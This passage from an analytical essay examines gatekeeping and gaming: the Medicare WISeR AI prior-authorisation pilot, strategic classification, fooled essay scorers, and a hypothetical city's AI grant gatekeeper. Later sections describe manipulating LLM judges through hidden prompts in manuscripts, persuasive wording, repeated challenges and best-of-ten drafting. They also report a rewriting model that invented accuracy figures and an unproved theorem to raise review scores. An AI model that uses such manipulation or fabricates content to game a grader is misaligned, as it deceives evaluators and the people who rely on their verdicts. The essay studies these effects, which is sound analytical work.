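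Some banks avoid the problem by refusing the customer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed banks along the south-western US border for a 2018 report. Nearly 80% had limited or not offered accounts to customers at high risk of money laundering because those customers drew extra regulatory attention. Customers a bank turns away don't appear in its count of false alarms. An August 2025 executive order told regulators to stop treating a customer's effect on a bank's reputation as a risk, but a customer who generates many alerts is still expensive to keep.

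Newer software may reduce the number of alerts. HSBC reports that a machine-learning system it developed with Google finds two to four times as much suspicious activity as its old rules did, with 60% fewer alerts. Nobody knows how much laundering either system missed. Vendors also sell language models that collect an analyst's evidence and draft the note or the report. In Takáts's terms, cheaper drafting lowers the threshold for filing. If a report costs $20 and the fine is $1 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 50,000. Unless the penalties change too, these tools could lead banks to file more defensive reports.

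### How prior authorisation works

A doctor who wants an insurer to approve a back injection sends a request with notes, scans and a record of what the patient has already tried. A reviewer compares these with the insurer's coverage criteria, which might require physiotherapy first. The file has to show medical necessity, meaning that the patient needs the treatment under those criteria. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that 69% of insured American adults consider this process a burden and 34% call it their biggest burden in getting care, apart from cost.

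The best figures on refusals come from Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Instead of having the government pay their doctors directly, members can choose a plan run by a private insurer, known as Medicare Advantage. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million requests in 2024 and refused 7.7% in whole or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

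The high success rate of appeals does not show that four in five refusals were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal strong cases and often add a document that the first request lacked. Successful appeals amount to about 9% of all refusals. The other 91% include patients who had no case and patients who gave up, so appeals can't show how many of those refusals were wrong. The health department's inspector general measured wrongful refusals more directly in a 2022 report, for which staff re-examined a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

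There is also good evidence that prior authorisation can work. *Ambulance Taxis*, by Eliason and colleagues, examines non-emergency ambulance rides to dialysis clinics. Medicare had paid billions of dollars for these rides, often for patients who could have taken a car. Requiring approval in advance cut spending much more than prosecutions and civil lawsuits did, and the study found no evidence of harm to patients' health.

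In *Rationing Medicine through Bureaucracy*, Brot-Goldberg, Burn and colleagues (2023) studied Medicare's random assignment of some low-income members to drug plans with different rules. When a plan required authorisation for a drug, people used it 26.8% less. About half of those who went without it took a related drug, and the rest took no substitute. The restrictions saved $96 per person a year in drug spending and cost about $10 in paperwork. These savings give insurers a reason to keep requiring authorisation, even though their customers resent it.

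### The WISeR pilot

Until 2026 prior authorisation was rare in traditional Medicare. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calculates that it applied to less than 1% of claims in the 2023 financial year. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR, which extended prior authorisation to 41 more types of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. About 6.4 million people in those states have traditional Medicare. The pilot will run until the end of 2031 unless Congress stops it.

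The services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for arthritis and skin substitutes, which doctors apply to wounds that won't heal. CMS chose services with published coverage criteria and a record of waste or fraud, and left out emergency care and anything that would be dangerous to delay. One technology company handles the reviews in each state, and CMS encourages these companies to use AI.

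A doctor in one of the six states can request approval before treating a patient, or treat first, send the bill, and have the vendor review the records before Medicare pays. Requests for approval go to the vendor with the patient's records, either directly or through Medicare's regular claims contractor. Medicare will generally pay if the vendor approves and will deny a claim for the treatment if the vendor refuses, though the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss the case with a clinician. *CMS launches WISeR Model* (2026), a guide for providers by the law firm DLA Piper, points out that a doctor can formally appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim, so appealing a refusal means first doing work that may go unpaid.

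A refusal under WISeR withholds payment but does not forbid the treatment, though for a costly procedure the effect may be nearly the same. Greg Landsman, an Ohio congressman who wants to end the pilot, predicted in Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026) that doctors would either go bankrupt or stop providing the care.

CMS also plans a system in which providers whose requests nearly always succeed may earn an exemption from review, a practice that insurers call gold carding. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), written for the vendors, includes a procedure for exempting providers and re-evaluating them later. Exemptions save work for providers and reviewers, but they mean trusting a doctor's next request because of past ones.

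### What the AI decides

A licensed clinician must review every refusal, but software can approve a request alone. Jeremy Friese, founder of Humata Health, the vendor in Oklahoma, told Bloomberg Government, "Under no circumstance ever can our computers say 'no'". He told Think Global Health that Humata approves 88% of requests immediately and sends the other 12% to a physician and a nurse, who approve many of those.

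Either the software or a clinician can approve a request, which makes this system a polyarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's terms. It should therefore wrongly block few requests but wrongly approve more. This prediction is weaker if clinicians tend to accept whatever reason kept the software from approving a request.

Approval rates appear to be lower elsewhere. A lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, alleges that Texas approved only 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review. If so, human reviewers approved more than half of the requests that were not approved at first. CMS records that EFF obtained through the suit show that two vendors refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months and Virtix Health, the vendor in Washington, refused more than it approved.

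Medicare Advantage insurers approve more than 92% of requests, but the comparison is unfair to WISeR because CMS picked services that it already suspected doctors of overusing. A high refusal rate could mean that CMS was right about those services or that the vendors were too strict. Only a re-examination of the refused files, like the inspector general's in 2022, could show which explanation is correct.

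It is also unclear how much of the work the AI does. Think Global Health reports that an unnamed software engineer at one vendor said the AI performs much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades. The engineer also claimed that CMS employees make the final decisions, which conflicts with the agency's published rules.

### How CMS pays the vendors

CMS pays the vendors a share of the money that Medicare does not spend. For a request that a vendor refuses in advance, CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* takes the average Medicare spending on that service in the region, applies a discount and the vendor's percentage, and then adjusts the result for the quality of the vendor's work. The vendor earns nothing for an approval. It loses its payment for a refusal if the doctor resubmits successfully or wins an appeal, and it can collect only once for a given patient and service.

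The document gives no percentage. HFMA, a healthcare finance association, reports that the American Hospital Association told CMS in a letter that the figure was 10% to 20%, and attributed that range to the agency. The hospitals oppose the scheme. In January 2026, CMS and Friese declined to disclose the terms that Humata had negotiated.

The vendor's incentive to refuse is strongest where treatment is most expensive. Suppose the vendor's share is 15% and it pays $60 for a clinician's review, ignoring the discount. KFF puts average Medicare spending on a nerve-stimulator service at $17,200 in 2024, so a refusal that stands would earn the vendor about $2,580. Refusing would be profitable even if only one refusal in 40 stood. For an injection that costs Medicare $300, the vendor's share would be $45, which is less than the cost of the review, so the vendor would do better to approve the request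 at once.

CMS argues that its safeguards outweigh this incentive. Vendors bear the cost of every resubmission, so they have a reason to decide correctly the first time. CMS also audits their decisions and can withhold their pay or remove them from the pilot. But the records EFF obtained show that low quality scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%. A 10% cut would still leave the vendor $2,322 for refusing a stimulator, based on the figures above.

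Medicare already had another way to pay for reviews. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that Medicare reimburses its regular claims contractors for the cost of a review, whatever they decide. DLA Piper says that earlier Medicare audits, in which auditors were paid contingency fees, led to many denials and a large backlog of appeals.

### The first months

Vendors were supposed to answer within three days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS warned four of the six vendors between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter in early February, some of them 23 days old. CMS learned in late February that Arizona's vendor had sent no decision letters. CMS also questioned Virtix's pattern of denials and complained that some of the company's letters were blank or incomplete. The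 New Jersey and Arizona companies mostly blamed a rushed start, and the Arizona company said its problems had not affected clinical review.

Ohio's vendor, Innovaccer, chose to fail open: about a month before the launch, according to EFF, it told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software worked. Innovaccer called this "the only path available" because CMS would not postpone the launch. Patients could still face delays, because doctors also needed a tracking number and someone to answer their questions. One Ohio provider reported waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number.

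One request in the records that EFF released went unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey that Hanson also reports, 16 Washington hospitals said that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to finish within about two weeks. The state's hospital association ran the survey and a Democratic senator published it, so neither was neutral, but CMS's own letters support the general complaint. These delays came from missing portals, unsent letters and too few staff, and a model that reads a file in seconds does little for a patient if nobody sends out the decision.

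### What happened to treatment

Hannah Neprash, Michael Barnett and their team published the first study of WISeR's effects in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) summarises it. The team used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country from 2024 to June 2026. Patients in the pilot states received steroid injections 15% less often than expected from trends elsewhere, and the other reviewed services nearly 20% less often. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the changes behind those estimates.

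| Services | Change in the six pilot states | Change in other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other services under review | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for review but never included | −2% | +5% |

The last row makes the study more convincing. If something else had reduced care in these states, such as a shortage of pain specialists, the services not subject to review should have fallen too. They lagged slightly behind other states, but the difference was not statistically significant. If part of that lag was real, the effect of the review is somewhat smaller than the headline figures. But the records include patients who are not on Medicare, so the fall among patients WISeR covers may be larger.

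The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed. Some of the early fall was probably due to treatments being postponed from February to May. Barnett thinks doctors may be adapting quickly, and questions whether the extra paperwork is worth it if it changes little about who gets care. Neprash says the team cannot yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". The fall includes both requests that vendors refused and treatments that doctors stopped proposing, but a vendor's own figures would include only the refusals.

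### The dispute over WISeR

Supporters can point to waste in Medicare. Bloomberg Government reports a CMS estimate that the program spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on unnecessary or inappropriate services. Spending on skin substitutes rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, according to KFF, and federal investigators found several cases of fraud. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service they perform, which rewards them for doing more. Preventing unnecessary treatments, such as useless injections, also spares patients the risks.

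Spending on skin substitutes is nevertheless a weak argument for reviewing doctors' reasons. KFF found that the average price per service rose by 820% over those five years, while use rose by 84%. A reviewer who asks whether a patient needs the product can't lower its price. On the day WISeR began, CMS also introduced a nationwide fixed rate of about $127 per square centimetre, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. The rate doesn't require doctors to justify their decisions, and CMS expects it to cut spending on the products by nearly 90%.

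CMS maintains that WISeR leaves Medicare's coverage criteria unchanged and only requires the usual documents earlier. The health department, CMS's parent, therefore treated the notice that created the pilot as guidance and did not submit it to Congress. GAO disagreed in May 2026, finding that the new process could affect decisions on claims and so substantially affected the rights of doctors and patients, even though the criteria were the same. That finding allowed opponents to force a vote on repeal.

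The Senate defeated the repeal along party lines on 16 July (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*), by 46 votes to 50 (Hanson). Some Republicans also oppose the pilot. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off WISeR's funding. The bill stalled, and a temporary spending law kept the pilot running until 11 December 2026, when Congress must decide on funding again.

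### What carries over to a gatekeeper of reasons

A bank can be fined for passing a customer it should have flagged, and a WISeR vendor earns money from refusals, so both have a reason to err towards objecting. Eastmere would also have to choose what incentives to give a company it hired to run its gatekeeper. If the contract penalised the company only when a certified grant proved fraudulent, the company would learn to refuse doubtful clubs, much as banks report doubtful customers for fear of fines. Paying the company what each review costs it, as Medicare pays its regular contractors, would remove that pressure but give the company little reason to avoid either wrongful approvals or wrongful refusals.

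Eastmere could also copy WISeR's method of comparison. CMS chose the pilot's six states partly so that researchers could compare them with similar states outside it, and that comparison revealed a fall in care that a log of refusals would not have fully shown. If Eastmere started with half its departments, it could see whether the others kept proposing small grants that the first half had stopped proposing.

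The medical evidence applies less well to the verdicts themselves. A WISeR reviewer applies published criteria to a patient's records, many of which other people made for other purposes, such as a radiologist's report on a scan. An auditor can use the same file to check whether a refusal was right. Nobody has published criteria for whether a rowing club is worth an $80,000 grant, and most of the evidence would be the officer's own page. Two competent auditors could disagree without either making a mistake, so an error rate like the 13% the inspector general found would be hard to define.

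Doctors under WISeR can also treat first and argue about payment later, but the parks department couldn't act first under a hard veto. Vendors see thousands of similar injections, so a systematic error may show up in the totals. Eastmere may consider only one rowing club in ten years, and if the gatekeeper refuses it, the city will never learn what the club would have done for the riverbank.

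## How proposers learn to write for the gatekeeper

Doctors in the WISeR states may already be adapting to its reviews, and Eastmere's officers would adapt to their gatekeeper too. An officer whose first page comes back with five objections will write the next page with those objections in mind. Within a year, the department will probably have a template for writing these pages.

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them for control. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Before Eastmere has a gatekeeper, a clear and well-supported page is a fair sign of a good grant, because officers find a grant easier to explain when they have thought it through. Once the money depends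 on the page, they have a reason to improve the page even if the grant gets no better.

### When changing the text pays

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and can change, at some cost, what the Jury will look at. A Contestant who would otherwise be rejected makes the least costly change that secures acceptance, provided the gain exceeds the cost. In the paper's example, a school admits pupils partly by how many books their parents own, because that number correlates with success in class. Parents who learn of the rule can improve their child's chances of admission by filling an attic with unread books.

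The Jury wants a rule that still sorts people correctly after they have responded to it. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, as they do with books, where going from 50 to 100 means paying for 50 more. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in large cases. In tests on spam from a Brazilian social network, their approach beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming.

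Suppose Eastmere's gatekeeper gives each page a score equal to merit plus polish. Merit runs from 0 to 10 and is what the city wants to know. Polish is anything that raises the score without changing the grant. The pass mark is 6, and approval is worth 3 units of effort to the proposer. If each point of polish takes 2 units of effort, a proposer will add at most 1.5 points, so any grant with merit of 4.5 or more passes (assuming that proposers who would just break even go ahead). If each point takes 0.5 units, a proposer will add up to 6 points, and every grant passes, including those with no merit.

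The city can restore the intended result by raising the pass mark to 12, because with polish at 0.5 a point, only grants with merit of 6 or more can profitably reach it. But then no grant can pass on merit alone. A grant of merit 10 fails if its officer submits a plain page, while a grant of merit 6 passes with 6 points of polish.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proves that this side effect is general. It defines a rule's social burden as the average effort or expense deserving people need to be accepted. Under broad assumptions about that effort or expense, an institution always increases the burden when it makes its decisions more accurate than they would be if it ignored gaming. The table applies this measure to Eastmere, assuming that merit is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and that "deserving" means merit of 6 or more.

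| Cost of a point of polish | Pass mark | Lowest merit that passes | Average cost to deserving proposers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

When polishing a proposal becomes easier, deserving proposers end up spending more on it, because the city has to raise the passing mark much higher to keep out undeserving ones. At a mark of 12, deserving proposers spend an average of two-thirds of what approval is worth to them.

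The burden also falls unevenly. If a point of polish takes 1 unit of effort for a small department with no skilled writer and 0.5 for everyone else, that department can add only 3 points, so its grants need a merit of 9 to reach 12. Milli and colleagues show that stricter rules can widen such gaps between groups, illustrating this with American credit scores. They also doubt that real people respond as precisely as the model assumes. Some officers with good grants won't realise that they need to polish, so the city will refuse those grants.

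### Gaming and real improvement

An officer who reads the objection "no evidence that vandalism rises in July" may get the police records. That raises the score, but it isn't gaming, because the officer now knows more about the grant and may even drop it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when an evaluator who sees only the results can get people to put effort into useful work.

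In their classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework, and a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. Dishonesty raises either score faster than studying does. But to match what an hour of study adds to both scores, the student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. A teacher who weights the test and homework correctly can therefore make studying the student's best choice.

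If cheating and copying each added 5 units an hour, 24 minutes of each would replace the hour of study. The student could use the remaining 12 minutes to raise the grade further, and so would not study under any scheme that rewards better marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whether a grading scheme can induce the desired effort depends on how much effort the dishonest substitutes take to replace it, and that no scheme can if they take little enough. They also prove that if any sensible scheme can induce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum of the marks can too.

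Eastmere is in the same position as the teacher. Fetching the police records might improve an officer's scores for evidence, reasoning and budget, which is a reason to fetch them. But a language model can write a plausible paragraph for each criterion in seconds. Once faking all three takes less effort than fetching the records, changing the criteria's weights won't get officers to do the research. The city would have to make faking harder, for instance by checking claims against records.

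*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where people can manipulate their results, improve or do nothing. The overall pattern in this model depends on how hard manipulation and improvement are relative to each other and how well each works, while moving the pass mark only changes who does what. Some people who could pass for certain by improving will risk manipulation instead because it's easier. If improvement is hard enough, people either manipulate or do nothing.

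The outlook is better when the same people face many tests. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) compares a person who never games with one who never improves, over an endless series of tests designed to encourage improvement. Under some conditions, it finds that the person who never games does better in the long run. In its simulations, never gaming also beat random mixtures of gaming and improving. One plausible reason is that an improvement carries over to the next test, while polish has to be redone. A parks department that applies every month might find it worth building a good database of vandalism, but a department that applies once would not.

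People can also make undesirable changes to the proposal itself to suit the criteria. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's worry about software that predicts child neglect partly from a family's use of public services. Families who know this may avoid food stamps and public housing for fear of being labelled high-risk. Eastmere's departments might similarly stop proposing grants for difficult teenagers, because the benefits are hard to document, and propose new benches instead.

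### Nonsense essays with top marks

Testing companies faced these problems decades before language models. When Ellis Page developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, he accepted that a computer couldn't measure how well a student chose words. But it could count uncommon words, and better writers tend to use more of them. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that e-rater, the scoring engine of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), still followed that approach half a century later, scoring vocabulary by the length and rarity of words and organisation by the number and length of paragraphs.

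In 2014 Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, and three students built a program that generated a nonsense essay from up to three keywords. One essay included the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted 38 essays to ETS's practice site for the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to American graduate schools. Sixteen got the top mark of 6, including the one quoted here, and none got less than 4. Fourteen of the sixteen were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit.

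ETS responded with a filter. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) reports that the filter distinguished the program's essays from genuine ones with 100% accuracy. Of 434,656 real exam submissions, it flagged only 76, and human markers had already given all of those the lowest score or judged them impossible to score.

Perelman replied that the filter solved a problem that didn't exist, since nobody could run the program in an exam room. Real candidates memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, which the filter would miss. ETS's own researchers had found that e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human markers did on one task. They suggested this might be because coaching schools there have students memorise long passages. The filter could detect one program's output, but the updated e-rater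 still gave that nonsense high marks. On one task, almost all of it got a 5 out of 6.

Ordinary candidates may have had trouble exploiting this weakness. Cahill and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in exam essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores didn't change.

Language models have largely fixed this weakness, because a current model would immediately flag Perelman's essays as nonsense. But proposers can also use language models to game the gatekeeper more effectively, by submitting a page that reads well and meets every criterion but whose claims nobody has checked.

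### Rewriting papers to please an AI reviewer

Baumann and colleagues measured how much rewriting alone can raise a paper's score. They gave a language model each of the 60 ICLR papers that their AI reviewers had scored, along with its review, and told it to raise the score, which could run from 1 to 10. The rewriting model couldn't run experiments, so it had no new results to add. The AI reviewer then scored the new version. They tested all 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. The models were released between September 2025 and March 2026.

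The average score rose by 0.45 points, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every condition. Each rewrite cost about $0.25 and needed no human help. Baumann and colleagues call the practice "paper laundering" and point out that it breaks no current conference rule, unlike hiding instructions in a paper.

A gain of 0.45 is modest. On the AI reviewers' scale, 4 meant just below the standard for acceptance and 6 just above it, so the average rewrite covered less than a quarter of that distance. It would change the outcome mainly for papers near that standard. But by Hardt and colleagues' rule, the price of a rewrite matters as much as the gain. If acceptance is worth only $100 to an author, a $0.25 rewrite pays for itself when it raises the chance of acceptance by 0.25 percentage points.

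One objection is that the rewritten papers may be better. The model rewrote them in response to a list of weaknesses and questions, and a paper that explains its method more clearly arguably deserves a higher score. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can help authors write more readably, but reply that these rewrites had no human oversight and aimed at the AI reviewer's preferences rather than at the science. Authors remain responsible for whatever the model adds, so they risk committing misconduct without knowing it. Baumann and colleagues add that clearer writing would still have a downside if it made all papers alike.

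Baumann and colleagues support the reply with two checks on what the rewriting changed. The rewrites added 78% more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", than they removed, and 45% more words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust". They also read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained a section of invented accuracy figures, and another had gained a theorem with no proof.

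The invented figures are conclusive for that paper, since it got a higher score for being less truthful. The wider claim is less certain because the five papers came from those with large gains, where invention may be more common, and word counts can't show whether an explanation became clearer. A stronger test would have human experts score both versions without knowing which was which. If they also preferred the rewrites, some of the 0.45 would be real improvement.

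### Persuasion, challenges and hidden instructions

An LLM judge can also respond to wording that has no bearing on the merits. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with maths solutions, whose correctness doesn't depend on how they are presented. The researchers added persuasive language to solutions in six sets of problems, and the judges raised their scores for incorrect solutions by up to 8% on average. Larger models were not much more resistant, and the effect persisted when the researchers tried to counter it in the judges' instructions.

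Proposers can also argue with a verdict. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, gave two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 100 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. When they repeated the same question, 2 of the 200 verdicts changed. When they challenged each verdict and argued for the other answer, 49% changed. Of the reversals they could compare with human preferences, 64% moved away from the answer people preferred. The models' stated confidence was high throughout, so it didn't help identify which verdicts would change under challenge.

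In a second version of the test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half of the challenges supported that verdict. A smaller share of verdicts changed (19%), and the judges ended up no closer to the answer that the challenge favoured. The figures imply that the judges changed their minds about as often when the challenge agreed with them as when it disagreed, so the challenges seem to have unsettled the judges more than they persuaded them.

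Proposers will challenge refusals and leave approvals alone, so a challenge can help them even if it only makes the gatekeeper decide again at random. If the verdict changes, it changes from refusal to approval. In a further test with several challenges in a row, 27 of 59 verdicts flipped at least once. Some later flipped back, but a proposer who could stop at the first approval would avoid that.

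Some authors have tried to instruct the AI reviewer directly. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) discusses 18 research manuscripts, found online in July 2025, that contained instructions to AI reviewers hidden from human readers. One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who were using AI improperly. Lin rejects that defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors, and someone who only wanted to catch such reviewers would not need to ask for praise.

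Baumann and colleagues report that in 2026 the organisers of the ICML conference watermarked copies of papers to identify reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. The organisers flagged about 1% of reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result.

The 18 manuscripts show that some authors were willing to try hidden instructions, but not whether the instructions worked. Conferences can ban such instructions and search for them, but persuasive wording is harder to detect because it looks much like good writing.

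The dates of the models matter for all these results. Dutta and Moharir's judges were two years old when the study came out, and the newest model in any of these experiments dates from March 2026. Later models may well resist crude persuasion better, but they will also write more persuasively for the proposer. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, the newer of the two rewriting models gained more with every reviewer.

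### Why repeated tries favour the proposer

Like doctors under WISeR, Eastmere's officers can resubmit as often as they like. Resubmitting the same page would achieve little if the gatekeeper is as consistent as Dutta and Moharir's judges, but a rewritten page gets a new assessment. Suppose that every refused officer rewrites, and that every version, including the first, has a 90% chance of passing if the grant is good and a 20% chance if it is bad. The table counts only the 480 good and 120 bad grants that Eastmere's officials approve.

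| Attempts allowed | Good grants certified (of 480) | Bad grants certified (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 432 | 24 |
| 2 | 475 | 43 |
| 3 | 480 | 59 |
| 5 | 480 | 81 |
| 10 | 480 | 107 |

If rejecting a good grant is as harmful as approving a bad one, allowing a second attempt does more good than harm, since it lets through 43 more good grants and 19 more bad ones. A third attempt lets through about 4 more good grants and 15 more bad ones, and almost all the grants added by later attempts are bad. With ten attempts, the gate stops only 13 of the 120 bad grants.

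The real figures could be better for the city, because some officers with bad grants will give up, and a gatekeeper that has found a fatal flaw may find it again in every version. They could also be worse, because each refusal comes with a list of objections, so later versions should do better than the first. Baumann and colleagues' rewriting model worked from a list like this. The tedium of rewriting used to limit the number of attempts, but a language model can now produce many versions easily.

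### One target for everyone

An officer who writes for a human reviewer often doesn't know who will read the page. Reviewers differ, so a trick that works on one, such as adding statistics, may fail on another. Baumann and colleagues argue that the errors of several human reviewers partly cancel out for this reason, while AI reviewers make many of the same errors. Their rewrites raised scores from models made by two different companies, so switching suppliers might not protect a city from this kind of rewriting.

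A single gatekeeper also lets proposers share the cost of learning what it reliably approves. Suppose this takes $20,000 of trial and error. Few departments would spend that to win one $80,000 grant, but a consultant could recover it by selling the findings to 500 applicants for $40 each. The coaching schools that may have inflated e-rater's scores had the same advantage, because the same engine scored every candidate.

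The city could keep its criteria secret. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak defence, because details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that it favours insiders who know how the system works. In Eastmere, a department that submits 200 pages a year would soon infer most of the criteria from its refusals, while one that submits a single page would have to guess. Publishing the criteria would reduce the larger department's advantage, but it would also make gaming easier for both.

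### Drafting with the gatekeeper's own model

If Eastmere builds its gatekeeper on a commercial model, its officers can probably use the same model to write their pages. An officer could privately have the model write ten versions, score them all against the published criteria, and submit the best. If the scores of equally good drafts vary randomly with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of ten will score about 0.8 points above the average draft through luck alone. The city's records would show only one page that passed at the first attempt, so a limit on resubmissions would have no effect.

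The model might also give higher scores to its own writing. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, reviewers from OpenAI's GPT family tended to raise their scores after a rewrite more than Anthropic's Claude did, and both rewriting models were GPTs. This fits earlier findings that language models rate text they have written more highly. But the GPT reviewers may respond more to rewriting of any kind. Separating the two explanations would require a Claude rewriter, which the experiment didn't include.

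Even a model with no such preference would be a poor check on its own work, because it would probably miss the same gaps in review that it missed while drafting.

Proposers also benefit from a model that has been given the criteria. It will remind the officer to name the recipient and attach the budget, which prevents refusals unrelated to merit, and it helps people who write badly or in a second language. The small department that had to pay twice as much for polish could now buy it at the same price as everyone else, so its grants would no longer need a merit of 9 to pass.

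The city loses information when officers have a model write their pages. When officers wrote their own, a vague or confused page was a sign that its author hadn't thought much about the grant. A model can turn three words from an officer into a careful argument about vandalism in July, even if the officer has never visited the riverbank. The page will meet the criteria, but it may have little to do with why the department wants to pay the rowing club.

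## How one gatekeeper narrows the range of acceptable arguments

If every department in Eastmere writes for one gatekeeper and drafts with the model it runs on, the city may hear fewer kinds of argument. Computer scientists call the underlying problem monoculture, which means that many decisions rely on the same or similar models, so their errors coincide. They borrowed the word from farming, where one disease can destroy a crop whose plants are all alike.

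The narrowing can take three forms. The same proposals may fail wherever they are submitted, reviewers may raise the same few points about every proposal, and proposers may all adopt the style that gets approved. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, two gatekeepers could refuse the same grant for different reasons, and proposals could start to sound alike while the city kept funding the same mixture of grants.

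### The same refusal everywhere

A rowing club that Eastmere turns down can apply to the county or a charitable foundation. As long as these funders judge separately, they form what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, in which one approval is enough. If each of three funders wrongly refuses 10% of good projects, and their errors are independent, all three refuse only one good project in a thousand. If they all use the same gatekeeper with the same criteria, all three refuse one in ten, even though no funder has become less accurate.

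A shared model can also make decisions worse overall, as *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows. The paper models firms hiring from one pool of candidates. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or buys a ranking from a vendor, who sells every firm the same one. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. For two firms, and under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, the paper proves that a more accurate algorithm can leave both firms worse off. However good the firms' own evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to use whatever its rival does, but both are worse off when they both use it than when neither does.

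A small case with funders instead of firms shows how. Two foundations will each fund one of three projects, of which only the best is worth anything, and a coin toss decides who picks first. Each foundation has a panel that ranks the best project first 57% of the time. A vendor offers a model that does so 60.5% of the time. (The figures use one of the ranking models in the paper, in which every pair of projects in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely. Here each such pair makes it half as likely for a panel and 0.45 times as likely for the model.)

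| Who ranks the projects | Chance that a given foundation funds the best one | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses its own panel | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| Only one uses the model | 46.5% with the model, 43.0% with the panel | 89.5% |
| Both use the model | 43.9% | 87.7% |

A foundation does better by buying the model whether the other lacks it (46.5 against 44.2) or has it (43.9 against 43.0). But when both buy it, each does slightly worse than when neither had it (43.9 against 44.2). The loss arises when the first foundation picks a worthless project. A second panel making its own ranking then finds the best project 73% of the time, while the next project on the shared list is the best only 69% of the time.

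The loss is tiny, and with these panels it occurs only if the model ranks the best project first between about 59% and 62% of the time. Above that range, the shared model does better than the separate panels. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example with three firms and four candidates, where a candidate's value lies between 0 and 1, each firm gets 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 with human evaluators. In another of their examples the loss is about 4%. They also describe kinds of error for which sharing makes no difference, or even helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The theory shows that a better shared model can lower the quality of decisions, but it gives little reason to expect a large loss. It also assumes that the deciders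 compete for the same candidates, which Eastmere's departments do only if the money runs out.

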